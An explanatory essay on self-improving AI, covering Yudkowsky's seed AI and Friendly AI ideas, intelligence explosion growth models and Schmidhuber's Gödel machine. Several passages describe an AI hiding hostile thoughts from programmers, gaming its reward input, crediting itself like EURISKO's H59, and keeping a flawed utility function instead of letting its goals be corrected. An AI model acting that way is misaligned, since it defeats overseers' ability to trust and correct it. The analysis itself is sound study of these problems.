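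He described four stages, which he called epochs, in an AI's understanding of its own code. The chess program from the opening example, which searches all 810,000 positions four moves ahead, could in principle pass through all four stages.

In the first epoch, the AI can change code only in ways that keep the same method, as an optimising compiler does. The chess program would run faster but still look at all 810,000 positions. In the second, the AI has simple beliefs about the purpose of a piece of code. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed. A programmer can build one as a linked list or as an array, and an AI in this epoch would understand what the two have in common. If the chess program's self-model records that the search routine exists to find the best move, a routine that skips irrelevant continuations is a valid substitute for one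 that looks at them all.

An AI in the third epoch can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, to the algorithm responsible, so it can invent and test new algorithms. In the fourth, it has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system, and can trace that concept through its observations of its own thinking to the source code. Yudkowsky added that an AI able to invent algorithms will not necessarily invent good ones. He also thought that the AI of 2002 could not reach even the second epoch if it had to work things out for itself.

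### From better design to better designer

Yudkowsky divided self-improving processes into an improver and the store of material it works on. In weak self-improvement, only the store gets better. Human knowledge, for example, has grown exponentially because each discovery makes others easier, while the brains that make the discoveries have stayed about the same. In strong self-improvement, changes to the store also make the improver more intelligent. He knew of no natural process that did this, so he considered the growth of human culture a poor guide to the growth of a seed AI. He thought a seed AI's growth might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

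Yudkowsky (2002) drew the same distinction in a February 2002 mailing-list post headed "Re: Seed AI milestones". He was replying to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had described three kinds of self-modification by analogy with the brain. A human brain changes its knowledge and its high-level ways of learning while its low-level machinery stays fixed. A more flexible brain could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals, and a third could rebuild itself at the molecular level. Yudkowsky equated the first kind with weak self-improvement, or learning, and the other two with strong self-improvement. He thought the difference between the second and third seemed to be whether a mind consciously modified its mental content or its source code. The three categories make sense without the brain analogy, which fits them only loosely because a new neurotransmitter looks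 more like new machinery than new content.

The chess program would be learning if it raised the value of a bishop by a fixed rule after a thousand games. It would be deliberately changing its mental content if it noticed that trading queens when ahead was losing games, worked out why, and stopped doing it. It would be deliberately changing its source code if it replaced its search routine. People make the first two kinds of change all the time. A program can learn without a model of itself, and it can drop a bad habit without reading its code, but a seed AI also had to be able to rewrite its code and understand what it was doing.

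Suppose the program has reached the third epoch and replaces its search routine with the one that skips irrelevant continuations. How much the new routine skips depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If the order is random, a common rule of thumb gives about 27,000 final positions, down from 810,000. If the best moves come first, there are about 1,800. So the program next writes a routine that sorts the moves. Sorting would have wasted time in the old design, which searched everything anyway, but the first improvement made it useful. A program that edited by guesswork could easily have tried sorting first, found that it slowed the search, and discarded the idea.

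Yudkowsky called the start of this process self-encapsulation. Once the AI has improved a component, that component is partly its own work, so anything that later makes the AI more intelligent may lead it to improve the component again. If the AI has taken over only a few small parts of itself, these secondary gains will be small compared with the programmers' contributions.

None of this makes the chess program a better programmer. Even if it also used the search routine to look for rewrites, the saving would not carry over, because the routine skips continuations that one of the players would never allow, and there is no opponent when the program is editing code. For one improvement to help it make the next, the program would have to improve something it uses for both playing and programming. Memory is one candidate. If the program got better at recalling past cases that resemble the present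 one, it would recall similar positions when playing and similar bugs when programming, so it would be better at writing its next change. This is why Yudkowsky insisted on general intelligence first. He compared skills such as learning and self-improvement to the central squares in chess, because strength there helps everywhere else.

### Five levels, with code at the bottom

All of this could give the impression that a seed AI is an open book to anyone who can read its source code. Yudkowsky thought otherwise. In his theory a mind has five levels of organisation, each built on the one below:

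- **Code**, which corresponds to neurons in a brain.
- **Sensory modalities**, such as sight, or the proposed sense for code.
- **Concepts**, which the mind abstracts from experience and stores for reuse.
- **Thoughts**, which combine concepts into temporary structures, much as a sentence combines words.
- **Deliberation**, the sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan and design.

He thought the worst mistake in AI was to skip the levels in between and write concepts or thoughts directly as code, as symbolic AI did with its Lisp tokens. If someone gave every token a random new name, he argued, nobody could work out whether G0025 used to mean "hamburger" or "chair". A mind with a real concept of a butterfly would have formed it from many experiences of butterflies. A programmer could read every line of a seed AI's code and understand how it forms concepts in general without learning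 what it had come to think about butterflies.

The AI was to be better placed to understand itself, because its designers would give it access to every level. Computers can record each step they take and copy their own state exactly. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI with these abilities could observe how it forms memories, directs its attention and encodes a concept, all of which are hidden from human introspection. He also wanted programmers to avoid what he called opacity. If they had to supply a concept by hand, it should be in a form the AI could have created itself, so that the AI could take it apart and change it.

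He was frank about the drawback of relying on code. Human-written programs are "crystalline", meaning that flipping one random bit usually crashes them. Neural networks tolerate small changes, which makes them easier to train. A machine can follow ordinary code step by step, but it has to understand each change because careless ones do so much damage.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the AI has to be able to understand itself, and its designer has to plan for the possibility that nobody else can. The paper lists assumptions that a cautious designer should make. One is that people cannot see what the AI is thinking, and that it could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried. Another is that the AI understands its own goal system and can change it in any way it likes. Yudkowsky considered it too comfortable to assume that the AI has "self-opaque neural nets" and lacks the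 skill to rewrite its goals completely.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to have this legibility because people would have designed it in. He argued that if people could build an AI and improve it to human level, it would be biological chauvinism to claim that the AI could never master the programming problem that humans had already solved. This argument is persuasive if the engineers improved the AI by understanding what they were doing. If they used a process they did not understand, an equally able AI could repeat it, but would have no explanation of its own workings to start from.

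### Keeping goals through rewrites

An AI that can change anything about itself can also change its goals. Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, even after improving far past the human level. He wanted their goals to survive drastic changes in intelligence and design, made in hours or weeks without human help. He thought a rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he assumed one partly out of ordinary engineering caution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing it should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

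In his goal systems, the AI would value a few things for their own sake, and anything else only as far as it expected that to lead to them. He imagined a world in which people fight over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller there values human life, so it wants few accidents and treats the choice between left and right as a question of fact. If a rewrite improved its knowledge, it might move all the cars to the other side without changing its goal.

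The AI also needed a correct description of its goals. If a programmer changed the goal system directly but not the AI's beliefs about it, the AI would work from its old beliefs the next time it rewrote that part of itself, and the change would be lost. Yudkowsky concluded that a change to the goals would last through further self-improvement only if it also appeared in the AI's beliefs about them. This is a stronger version of Minsky's requirement that a machine should update its model of itself. It also means that if the description contains a mistake, the AI can rewrite correct code to match it.

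Yudkowsky thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he considered it less important to give the AI the right list of rules than to make it want to find and correct mistakes in its own goals. He called this the structural problem, and thought it was the part of the work that ordinary AI research would not solve along the way.

Good structure may still be too unreliable if the AI rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive a thousand rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Yudkowsky (2006) used computer chips as an example of a higher standard of reliability in a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in 2008.

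A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, so engineers try to prove that the design is correct. People can plan such a proof but make mistakes in long formal arguments. Programs check each step very reliably, but if they have to find the whole proof themselves, the number of possibilities becomes unmanageable. The engineer therefore chooses the intermediate steps, and the program fills in and checks the details between them. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might have both abilities, inventing large new designs for itself and verifying them with extreme reliability. It might then stay "knowably stable in its goals" through many changes.

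Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only what the AI is trying to do. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this limit with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone inspecting the program could establish that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, but not that it would win.

The comparison with chips also leaves out the hardest part, which is specifying what to prove. Chip designers can do this exactly because arithmetic defines the product of two numbers, but nobody had a nearly as exact definition of "benefits humans". A chip also doesn't design its own successor, a complication that Yudkowsky examined in later work on Löb's theorem.

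### Whether each improvement is harder to find

The chess program's improvements got smaller. The first cut the number of positions by a factor of 30 and the second by at most a factor of 15. After that there was nothing left to gain, because a search that treats the final positions as unrelated cannot guarantee the same answer by looking at fewer than about 1,800. Perhaps self-improvement is always like this, and a seed AI would run out of things it was clever enough to improve.

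Yudkowsky stated the question in terms borrowed from nuclear physics. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and unlimited if k is 1 or more. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, k for neutrons was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The timing of the returns therefore matters as well as their size, and an AI that rewrites its own software might not have to wait for a new chip factory.

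In what Yudkowsky called the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. For many problems in computer science, each further step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the last. An AI that put w units of work into improving itself might therefore get back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908, using natural logarithms. If the AI reinvests that, it gets log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and another round changes the result by less than 0.0001. An intermediate view, which he attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, puts k slightly above 1. AI would then speed up the world economy over time, but each AI would contribute only a small part of the progress.

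He answered the pessimists by pointing to human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though it should have taken far longer over each advance if better minds were exponentially harder to find. Humans then developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to add hardware, speed up its processing and improve its algorithms, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

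The evolutionary argument counts against the strict logarithmic version of the objection. But Yudkowsky called his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified", and his earlier work gives a reason to doubt it. He wrote in 2002 that advances in intelligence and language tended to increase the selection pressure for more of both. If selection pressure was stronger in the later period, the later steps could have been more difficult and still have taken no longer. The point about human brains is sounder, but it shows only that an AI would have something extra to invest in. It doesn't settle how much the AI would gain from that investment. In 2013 Yudkowsky presented this as an open problem and said researchers should write down explicit growth curves and check them against history.

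## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

In 2006 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might verify its own redesigns as reliably as engineers verify chips. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a machine that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is worth making. The paper's first version appeared in September 2003 and its fifth in December 2006. The machine's closest forerunner was an algorithm by Marcus Hutter, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland.

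### Hutter's search for faster programs

Suppose a program solves a problem correctly but slowly, and nobody knows whether a faster one exists. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gave a procedure that looks for faster programs while it is solving the problem. It divides the computer's time among three processes:

- **Process A** (10%) writes out all the proofs in a formal system, one after another. Some of them establish that a program gives the same answers as the original on every input and always finishes within a certain time. A adds each such program to a list, along with its time bound.
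- **Process B** (10%) works out what these bounds come to for the present input, and keeps track of the lowest.
- **Process C** (80%) runs whichever program has the lowest bound so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again from the beginning each time. When a program finishes, C prints the answer and everything stops.

Hutter proved that the total time for an input x satisfies

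time(x) ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c

The inequality holds for every program that has a proof of the kind A looks for, including programs nobody has thought of. The program's proven time bound is t(x), while d and c depend on the program but not on the input. The factor of 5 comes from process C, which can take up to four times t(x) steps because of its restarts. It gets only 80% of the computing time, so the total is up to 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 times t(x). Schmidhuber reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Hutter later found he could bring the factor as close to 1 as he liked. The constant c covers the time needed to find the proof, and is too large for a direct implementation to be practical.

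Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns. The standard method takes about 2n³ operations. A method discovered in 1969 takes a number proportional to n^2.81, and nobody knew whether another method might need only a multiple of n² log n. If such a method and the required proofs exist, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most five times as long as that method, plus a constant. Omohundro drew on this result in 2008.

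Hutter's algorithm must be restricted to provable programs because some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones. The restriction also means that the algorithm can never appear on its own list, as the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. A proof inside the formal system that the algorithm always gives correct answers would also prove that the system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

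Hutter had also designed an agent that acts in a changing environment and chooses its behaviour by a similar search through proofs. In both designs the search procedure is fixed, so if it is a thousand times slower than it needs to be, it stays that slow. Schmidhuber put the proof searcher inside the code that the machine can rewrite, so a proof that the searcher could run faster would justify replacing it. He also dropped the requirement that a new program must work on every possible input, so a Gödel machine has to prove only what matters for its own goal.

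### The parts of the machine

In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber explains that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right software. This software has two parts, which initially share the computer's time in a fixed proportion.

The initial problem solver deals with the outside world. It takes inputs, produces outputs and collects rewards, and it can be any known method. Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), gives the example of Q-learning, a standard technique that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. The proof searcher, meanwhile, looks for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is useful. It reasons from axioms, which are statements that it may use without proving them. They come in six groups:

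| Axioms | What they describe | Example for a chess-playing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the computer's memory changes from one step to the next | The address of the next instruction goes up by 1 unless there is a jump |
| Reward | Which inputs count as rewards, and what each operation costs | A win adds 1 point and a draw adds ½ |
| Environment | How the inputs depend on the machine's outputs | The rules of chess, and anything known about the opponents |
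| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and statistics | The rule for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | What the memory contains at the first step | The code of the search routine and the proof searcher, bit by bit |
| Utility | What the machine is trying to maximise | Expected points from all the games still to come |

The environment axioms can be very weak. They might state only that the inputs follow some unknown probability distribution that a computer could calculate. The hardware and initial-state axioms describe the machine itself, including the code that holds the axioms, which seems to call for a description inside a description without end. Schmidhuber answers that some programs can print themselves. Here is one in Python:

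```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the same two lines. The program uses one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as data, so it does not need to contain a complete second copy of itself. Gödel used a similar trick to construct a mathematical formula that amounts to a claim that it has no proof. The Gödel machine is named after him.

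### What the machine has to prove

Schmidhuber's usual utility function is the reward that the machine can expect in the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

In this formula, s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each time step, and T is the last step of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value, calculated with the probabilities μ that the environment axioms allow. The vertical bar means "given". T can depend on what the machine does, so surviving longer may increase its utility. A designer could instead choose a different formula, such as one that uses the worst-case reward or the reward per hour.

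Since s contains the machine's program, the utility given by the formula depends partly on that program. Two machines in the same environment can have different utilities because one line of their code differs. Deciding whether to rewrite the code therefore means determining which of two memory states has the higher utility.

The machine sets aside three areas of memory for this question. One, called *switchprog*, holds a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. It could change any part of the software, but not the inputs or the clock, which the hardware controls. Another area holds the proof under construction. The third, *switchbit*, is a single bit that starts at 0, and setting it to 1 hands control to *switchprog*. The proof searcher looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

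u[ s with switchbit = 1, Env ] > u[ s with switchbit = 0, Env ]

Both sides refer to the same moment, which is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time. The left side is the expected reward if the machine starts the rewrite at that moment, and the right side is the expected reward if it carries on as it is, with the proof searcher still looking for other rewrites. The machine need not calculate either number if it can prove which is larger. For example, the proof might be easy if the rewrite would make a subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast and would take a negligible part of the machine's life.

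### How the search works

A searcher that wrote out all possible proofs in order of length would take exponentially longer to reach longer proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries out proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short program can produce a very long proof, for example by working through thousands of similar cases in a loop. Besides ordinary arithmetic, these programs have six special instructions:

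- **get-axiom** adds an axiom to the proof.
- **apply-rule** applies a rule of logic to two earlier lines of the proof and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the attempt ends.
- **delete-theorem** removes a line to free memory.
- **set-switchprog** makes a piece of code the current candidate for the rewrite.
- **state2theorem** reads part of the machine's memory and adds a line recording what it contained at a particular time.
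- **check** tests whether the last line is a target theorem. If it is, and there is enough time left to act on it, the instruction sets *switchbit* to 1 and starts the rewrite.

Nothing else can alter the proof, so a proof technique may waste time but cannot introduce an invalid step. EURISKO had no such protection until Lenat and his colleagues set aside code that the rest of the system could not modify. The Gödel machine can replace its instructions, but only after proving that doing so is useful.

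The state2theorem instruction lets the machine use observations in its proofs. If it has just played a game and stored the result, it can read the result from memory and use it as a line in a proof. It can do the same with its own code. The instruction must reject some requests, because certain parts of memory change while the machine is reading them. For example, the address of the next instruction changes as the machine carries out the instructions needed to read it. Because memory can change, each line also has a time stamp showing which step it describes. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a request at step 7,770,000 produces a line about the memory at step 7,775,555, because checking the request and reading the clock took 5,555 steps.

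The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability that its designer assigns to each in advance, usually higher for shorter ones. It works in phases with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, and in each phase a technique gets its share of the budget if that comes to at least one step. For example, a technique that has a probability of ⅛ and needs 1,000 steps to write its proof gets 1 step in the third phase, 2 in the fourth and 1,024 in the thirteenth, when it succeeds. By then the searcher has used at most 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,382 steps, about 16 times as many as running that technique alone would have taken. This factor is enormous for a technique with a very low probability, but it does not grow with the number of steps the technique needs.

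If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can keep the technique that worked and spend half its time on techniques that build on it. All this describes only the machine's initial searcher. Schmidhuber regards it as one option among many, and the machine can replace it.

### The global optimality theorem

A program that accepts the first improvement it finds may miss a better one. It can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where every small change makes the program worse. In the previous section, for example, sorting the moves helped the chess program only after another change.

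Schmidhuber's main result is that the Gödel machine's rewrites avoid this problem. He proved that, for any utility function that can be stated formally, and assuming the axioms are consistent, starting a rewrite that has passed the test has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one.

The machine can either run the current *switchprog* or keep searching. The utility of continuing the search includes the benefit of installing any rewrite it might find later, and the target theorem compares the current rewrite with that utility. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up soon, waiting would have the higher utility, and the machine would be unable to prove the target theorem for the current one.

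The argument is correct but modest, because the target theorem already contains nearly all of the conclusion. The difficult part is proving a target theorem, and the optimality theorem doesn't help with that. "Globally optimal" also means less than it seems to, because a rewrite is compared only with what this particular searcher would find in the time available. If the searcher is very poor, continuing to search is worth little, so a mediocre rewrite will count as optimal. A brilliant rewrite that the searcher would never find is left out of the comparison.

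The consistency condition matters because an inconsistent set of axioms proves every statement, including the target theorem for a rewrite that wrecks the machine. Consistent axioms can still be false. If a chess machine's environment axioms described every opponent as moving at random, the machine could validly prove that it should stop looking for threats. It would then rewrite itself to do so and lose to good players.

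People often asked Schmidhuber what would prevent later rewrites from doing damage, since the first one might replace the proof searcher. He answered that the first rewrite has to be useful with all its consequences taken into account, including every later rewrite it makes possible. This also applies to changes in how the machine makes changes. The program doesn't need a separate level to supervise the proof searcher, and another to supervise the supervisor, because a single proof covers them all. In *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, Schmidhuber extends the claim to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. Yudkowsky worried that a small chance of error in each rewrite would add up over a thousand rewrites. On Schmidhuber's account, the first proof has to allow for such errors, which makes it much harder to find.

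### The chess program as a Gödel machine

Suppose the chess program is now a Gödel machine with 1,000 games left to play. The numbers in this example are invented. The present search routine earns 0.50 points a game, and the routine that skips irrelevant continuations would earn 0.56. Installing any new routine takes as long as one game, which the machine forfeits. If the proof searcher keeps running, after 100 games it will find a third routine that earns 0.60.

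The proof searcher is evaluating two versions of the rewrite. One installs the skipping routine and leaves the proof searcher unchanged. The other also deletes the proof searcher, which frees enough computing time to raise the score to 0.57.

| Option | First 100 games | Last 900 games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | 100 × 0.50 = 50.00 | 899 × 0.60 = 539.40 | 589.40 |
| Install the routine, keep the proof searcher | 99 × 0.56 = 55.44 | 899 × 0.60 = 539.40 | 594.84 |
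| Install the routine, delete the proof searcher | 99 × 0.57 = 56.43 | 900 × 0.57 = 513.00 | 569.43 |

The target theorem is true of the rewrite that keeps the proof searcher, because 594.84 is more than 589.40. It is false of the rewrite that deletes the searcher, even though that version plays better than the present program, because the machine would give up the discovery it would otherwise make at game 100.

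The machine can justify installing the skipping routine first without predicting what its proof searcher will discover next, which it could hardly do in practice. Suppose the next discovery comes after N games. Until then, waiting earns 0.50 × N points, and installing the routine first earns 0.56 × (N − 1). After that the two options are equal. Installing first therefore earns more when N is at least 10, whatever the discovery is. The machine only has to prove that the next discovery is at least ten games away and that the search will go on as before after the rewrite.

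The machine also has to prove that the skipping routine earns more points. Logic alone can show that the routine chooses equally good moves and examines fewer positions. But the number of games it wins depends on the opponents, so the machine needs axioms about them or results from past games. Proofs and tests therefore differ less sharply than the opening section suggested. Hutter's algorithm would never accept that section's routine for discarding weak-looking moves, because the routine sometimes gives a different answer from the original. A Gödel machine could play 1,000 games with the routine, include the results in a proof and use its statistical axioms to show that the routine raises the expected score, even though it occasionally misses a sacrifice.

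### What a rewrite can change

A rewrite can be small. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine that tries to avoid hunger has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying. That proof is enough for a limited rewrite that sends it to the supermarket and leaves the details for later. Other rewrites might change how the machine divides its time between acting and searching for proofs, or add useful theorems to its axioms so it does not have to prove them again.

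The machine could also extend its own hardware. If it expects to live for 100 years, it might prove that using the first 10 to build a faster computer will bring more reward in total. In a very simple environment, where pressing a lever as fast as possible brings the greatest reward, it might instead delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and press the lever for ever. Schmidhuber says in the Serious Science lecture that the design formalises Good's remarks "in a certain sense". The qualification is important because Good's machines became steadily more intelligent, while a Gödel machine does so only if its utility function and environment make that worthwhile.

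### A machine that can read all of itself

Minsky wanted a self-improving program to have a model of its own workings. The Gödel machine has the most complete model possible, since it starts with a formal description of its hardware and software. In a 2005 paper on consciousness, also called *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes the machine as "conscious" or "self-aware" in the sense that its entire behaviour is "open to introspection" and modifiable. He offers this as a technical reason why self-awareness helps in solving problems. The machine works the same way whether or not this self-awareness has anything to do with conscious experience.

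EURISKO could read its control code too, but it couldn't work out what an edit would do before making it. In a Gödel machine, the hardware axioms describe the effect of every instruction, so the machine can use them to reason about how any edit would change its own calculations.

However, the description is at a very low level. It specifies which bits are in memory and how they change, without labelling any of them as a search routine. To prove something useful about the search routine, the machine would have to derive facts such as "this block of code returns the best move" from the behaviour of individual bits. Yudkowsky thought an AI would need a special sense for code to perceive such facts. Schmidhuber leaves them for the proof searcher to derive or the designer to supply. He ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add as axioms, so that the searcher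 does not have to prove them.

Schmidhuber does not insist that the axioms describe the entire initial program, because the machine can read its own code later with state2theorem. The machine also does not need a program in a conventional language. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), he writes that the hardware could be a recurrent neural network, whose outputs feed back into it as inputs. The program p would then be the initial pattern of activity in the network's artificial neurons. Exact rules govern how such a network changes from step to step, so axioms can describe it just as they describe a processor, although proving anything interesting about its behaviour from those axioms might be far more difficult.

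### Changing the utility function

The machine can rewrite all of its software, including its utility function. This raises the problem of the chess program that scores its losses as wins. Schmidhuber's answer is that the machine must evaluate any change to its utility function using its current one.

Suppose the chess machine would earn 0.50 points a game if it kept its scoring rule. With the new rule it would have no reason to avoid losing, and might earn only 0.20 points a game as counted by the old rule (both numbers are again invented). Over 1,000 games, switching would earn it 200 points instead of 500, so the target theorem is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

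The theorem allows the utility function to change. The machine could replace it with a formula that ranks all outcomes in the same order and takes less time to calculate. The lever-pressing machine could delete the function altogether, because it can press the lever without one. The purpose that each change must serve stays the same. Yampolskiy thought that a self-improving system might have to keep its goals and its verification module fixed. Schmidhuber leaves both open to change, and relies on the machine to judge each change by the old goal and reject any that would harm it.

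This protects a bad utility function as well as a good one. Yudkowsky expected programmers to make mistakes and wanted an AI that would look for them in its goals. A Gödel machine has no reason to do so, since a corrected utility function would usually lead to worse results by the standard of the existing one.

The machine can also satisfy its utility function in ways the designer did not intend. One of Schmidhuber's reward axioms adds 3 to the total whenever a particular input consists of two 1s. If the machine could keep that input at two 1s all the time, the optimality theorem would count in favour of doing so, even if the input no longer meant what the designer intended. The machine would not need to alter its utility function. EURISKO's heuristic H59 got its high rating in much the same way, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

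### Earlier machines that learned to change themselves

Schmidhuber had worked on self-modifying learners for more than fifteen years before the Gödel machine, and most of them did not involve proofs. The first used genetic programming and appeared in his 1987 thesis. In 1993 he published "A self-referential weight matrix", on a neural network that alters its own weights, a job normally done by a separate training procedure. The network's weights helped determine how they themselves changed.

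During the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues also developed the success-story algorithm, which tested self-modifications by their results. The learner could change its own behaviour, including how it made further changes. From time to time the algorithm reviewed the learner's whole history and undid any modification that had not led to a faster flow of reward. Suppose a learner earned 0.50 points a game before one modification, 0.54 after it, and 0.52 after a second. The algorithm would keep the first modification and undo the second. Schmidhuber reports that such learners solved a complex task in an environment that they could only partly observe and that was far larger than most in the research of the time.

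Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the success-story algorithm could only measure what had already happened and did not necessarily favour the best possible changes. Measurement is also a problem when one decision affects the learner's whole lifetime, since a robot cannot repeat its lifetime to find out which program suits it best, the way a chess program can play 1,000 practice games. A proof can establish this in advance. However, the success-story algorithm ran on real computers and needed no description of how the learner worked.

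Schmidhuber suggests using these earlier methods as the initial problem solver in a Gödel machine. A network that adjusts its own weights could play the games while the proof searcher looked for something better. The Gödel machine needs a formal description of itself because it requires proof, whereas the 1993 network could modify itself without one.

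## Obstacles to building a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite would be useful, and most of the difficulty in building one comes from this requirement. The proof may take too long to find, may not exist, or may rest on false axioms. A subtler problem, which Yudkowsky and others studied from about 2012, is that such a machine has trouble proving that its own proofs are reliable.

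### The cost of the search

The simplest way to find a proof is to go through all possible proofs in order of length, as Hutter's algorithm does. If the shortest proof that a rewrite is useful is 1,000 bits long, the number of candidates of that length is

2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

A computer that checked 10¹⁸ candidates a second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds to try every possible 1,000-bit proof, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Even 1,000 bits is very short for a proof. At eight bits a character, it is 125 characters, and Schmidhuber's axiom describing how the address of the next instruction goes up by 1 takes about 100.

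Schmidhuber's own searcher tries programs that write proofs, so its running time depends on the length of the shortest such program. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, and a 40-bit program can write the proof in 1,000 steps, the searcher will succeed within 2⁵¹ steps, or 26 days at a billion steps a second. If the shortest program has 60 bits, the search could take 75,000 years. A proof with no pattern needs a program about as long as itself, which brings back a factor of around 10³⁰¹.

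This is compatible with Schmidhuber's theorem that the search is asymptotically optimal. By this theorem, if some proof technique needs f(k) steps for a task of difficulty k, the searcher needs at most a constant times f(k). The constant is roughly 1 divided by the technique's probability and can be astronomically large, but asymptotic optimality ignores constants. By this standard, a method that takes 10³⁰¹ × n² steps on a problem of size n is as good as one that takes n² steps and better than one that takes n³ steps, although the n³ method is faster for every n below 10³⁰¹.

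Schmidhuber makes the same criticism of Hutter's algorithm, whose hidden slowdowns he puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The Gödel machine can escape such slowdowns by rewriting its searcher, but the initial searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed.

Some first rewrites take little computation to find. Hutter's reward-seeking agent, which can serve as the initial problem solver, begins by examining every proof up to a chosen length L, which takes a number of steps proportional to L × 2^L. If the machine could be earning rewards by pressing a lever instead, there may be a short proof that it should stop examining proofs and press the lever. That proof would be short because the initial program suits the environment so badly, so we can infer little from this example about how hard it would be to improve a good program.

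Critics also pointed out that the theorem provers of the time needed human help at crucial points. Schmidhuber replied that important proofs increasingly depended on automated search, and that people face the same limits when a proof is hard to find. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. But mathematicians devised the proof and used a computer to work through its many cases. The proof is closer to Yudkowsky's example of chip verification, where an engineer chooses the intermediate steps, than to a machine finding its own proof.

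All these figures are for a searcher that starts with little information about where to look. A designer who could give the right techniques a high probability would greatly reduce the computation needed, but would first have to solve much of the problem. Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, calls the proof searcher "clearly the crucially hard component" in his notes on the design, and writes that assuming one exists almost feels like cheating.

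If the machine never finds a proof, it loses only the computing time spent searching. Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on implementing the machine. In a paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), they argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless, because before the first rewrite it uses only a fixed share of the computer's time, perhaps half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. But the original program could have used the faster computer too, so the searcher still takes half the available computing time.

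### Useful rewrites without a proof

Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. If the target theorem for a useful rewrite is one of them, the machine must ignore that rewrite, however long it searches. Schmidhuber accepts this and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine will never prove any target theorem. A real machine must also ignore rewrites whose proofs are too long to find with the time and memory it has.

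People often raised Rice's theorem as a further objection. It implies, for example, that no program can correctly determine, for every possible chess program, whether that program will ever make an illegal move. But it may be easy to prove that a particular program never will, such as one that checks each move against a list of legal moves before playing it. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime will deal with a limited number of events. Researchers usually don't know in advance whether a program has a provable improvement. They find out by trying, and he thinks a Gödel machine could do the same.

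His more general reply is that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". This is true of people who insist on proof, but engineers regularly accept changes based on tests. The chess routine that discards weak-looking moves, for example, scores 540 points in 1,000 games against the old version. An engineer might install it, keep a copy of the old one, and switch back if results got worse.

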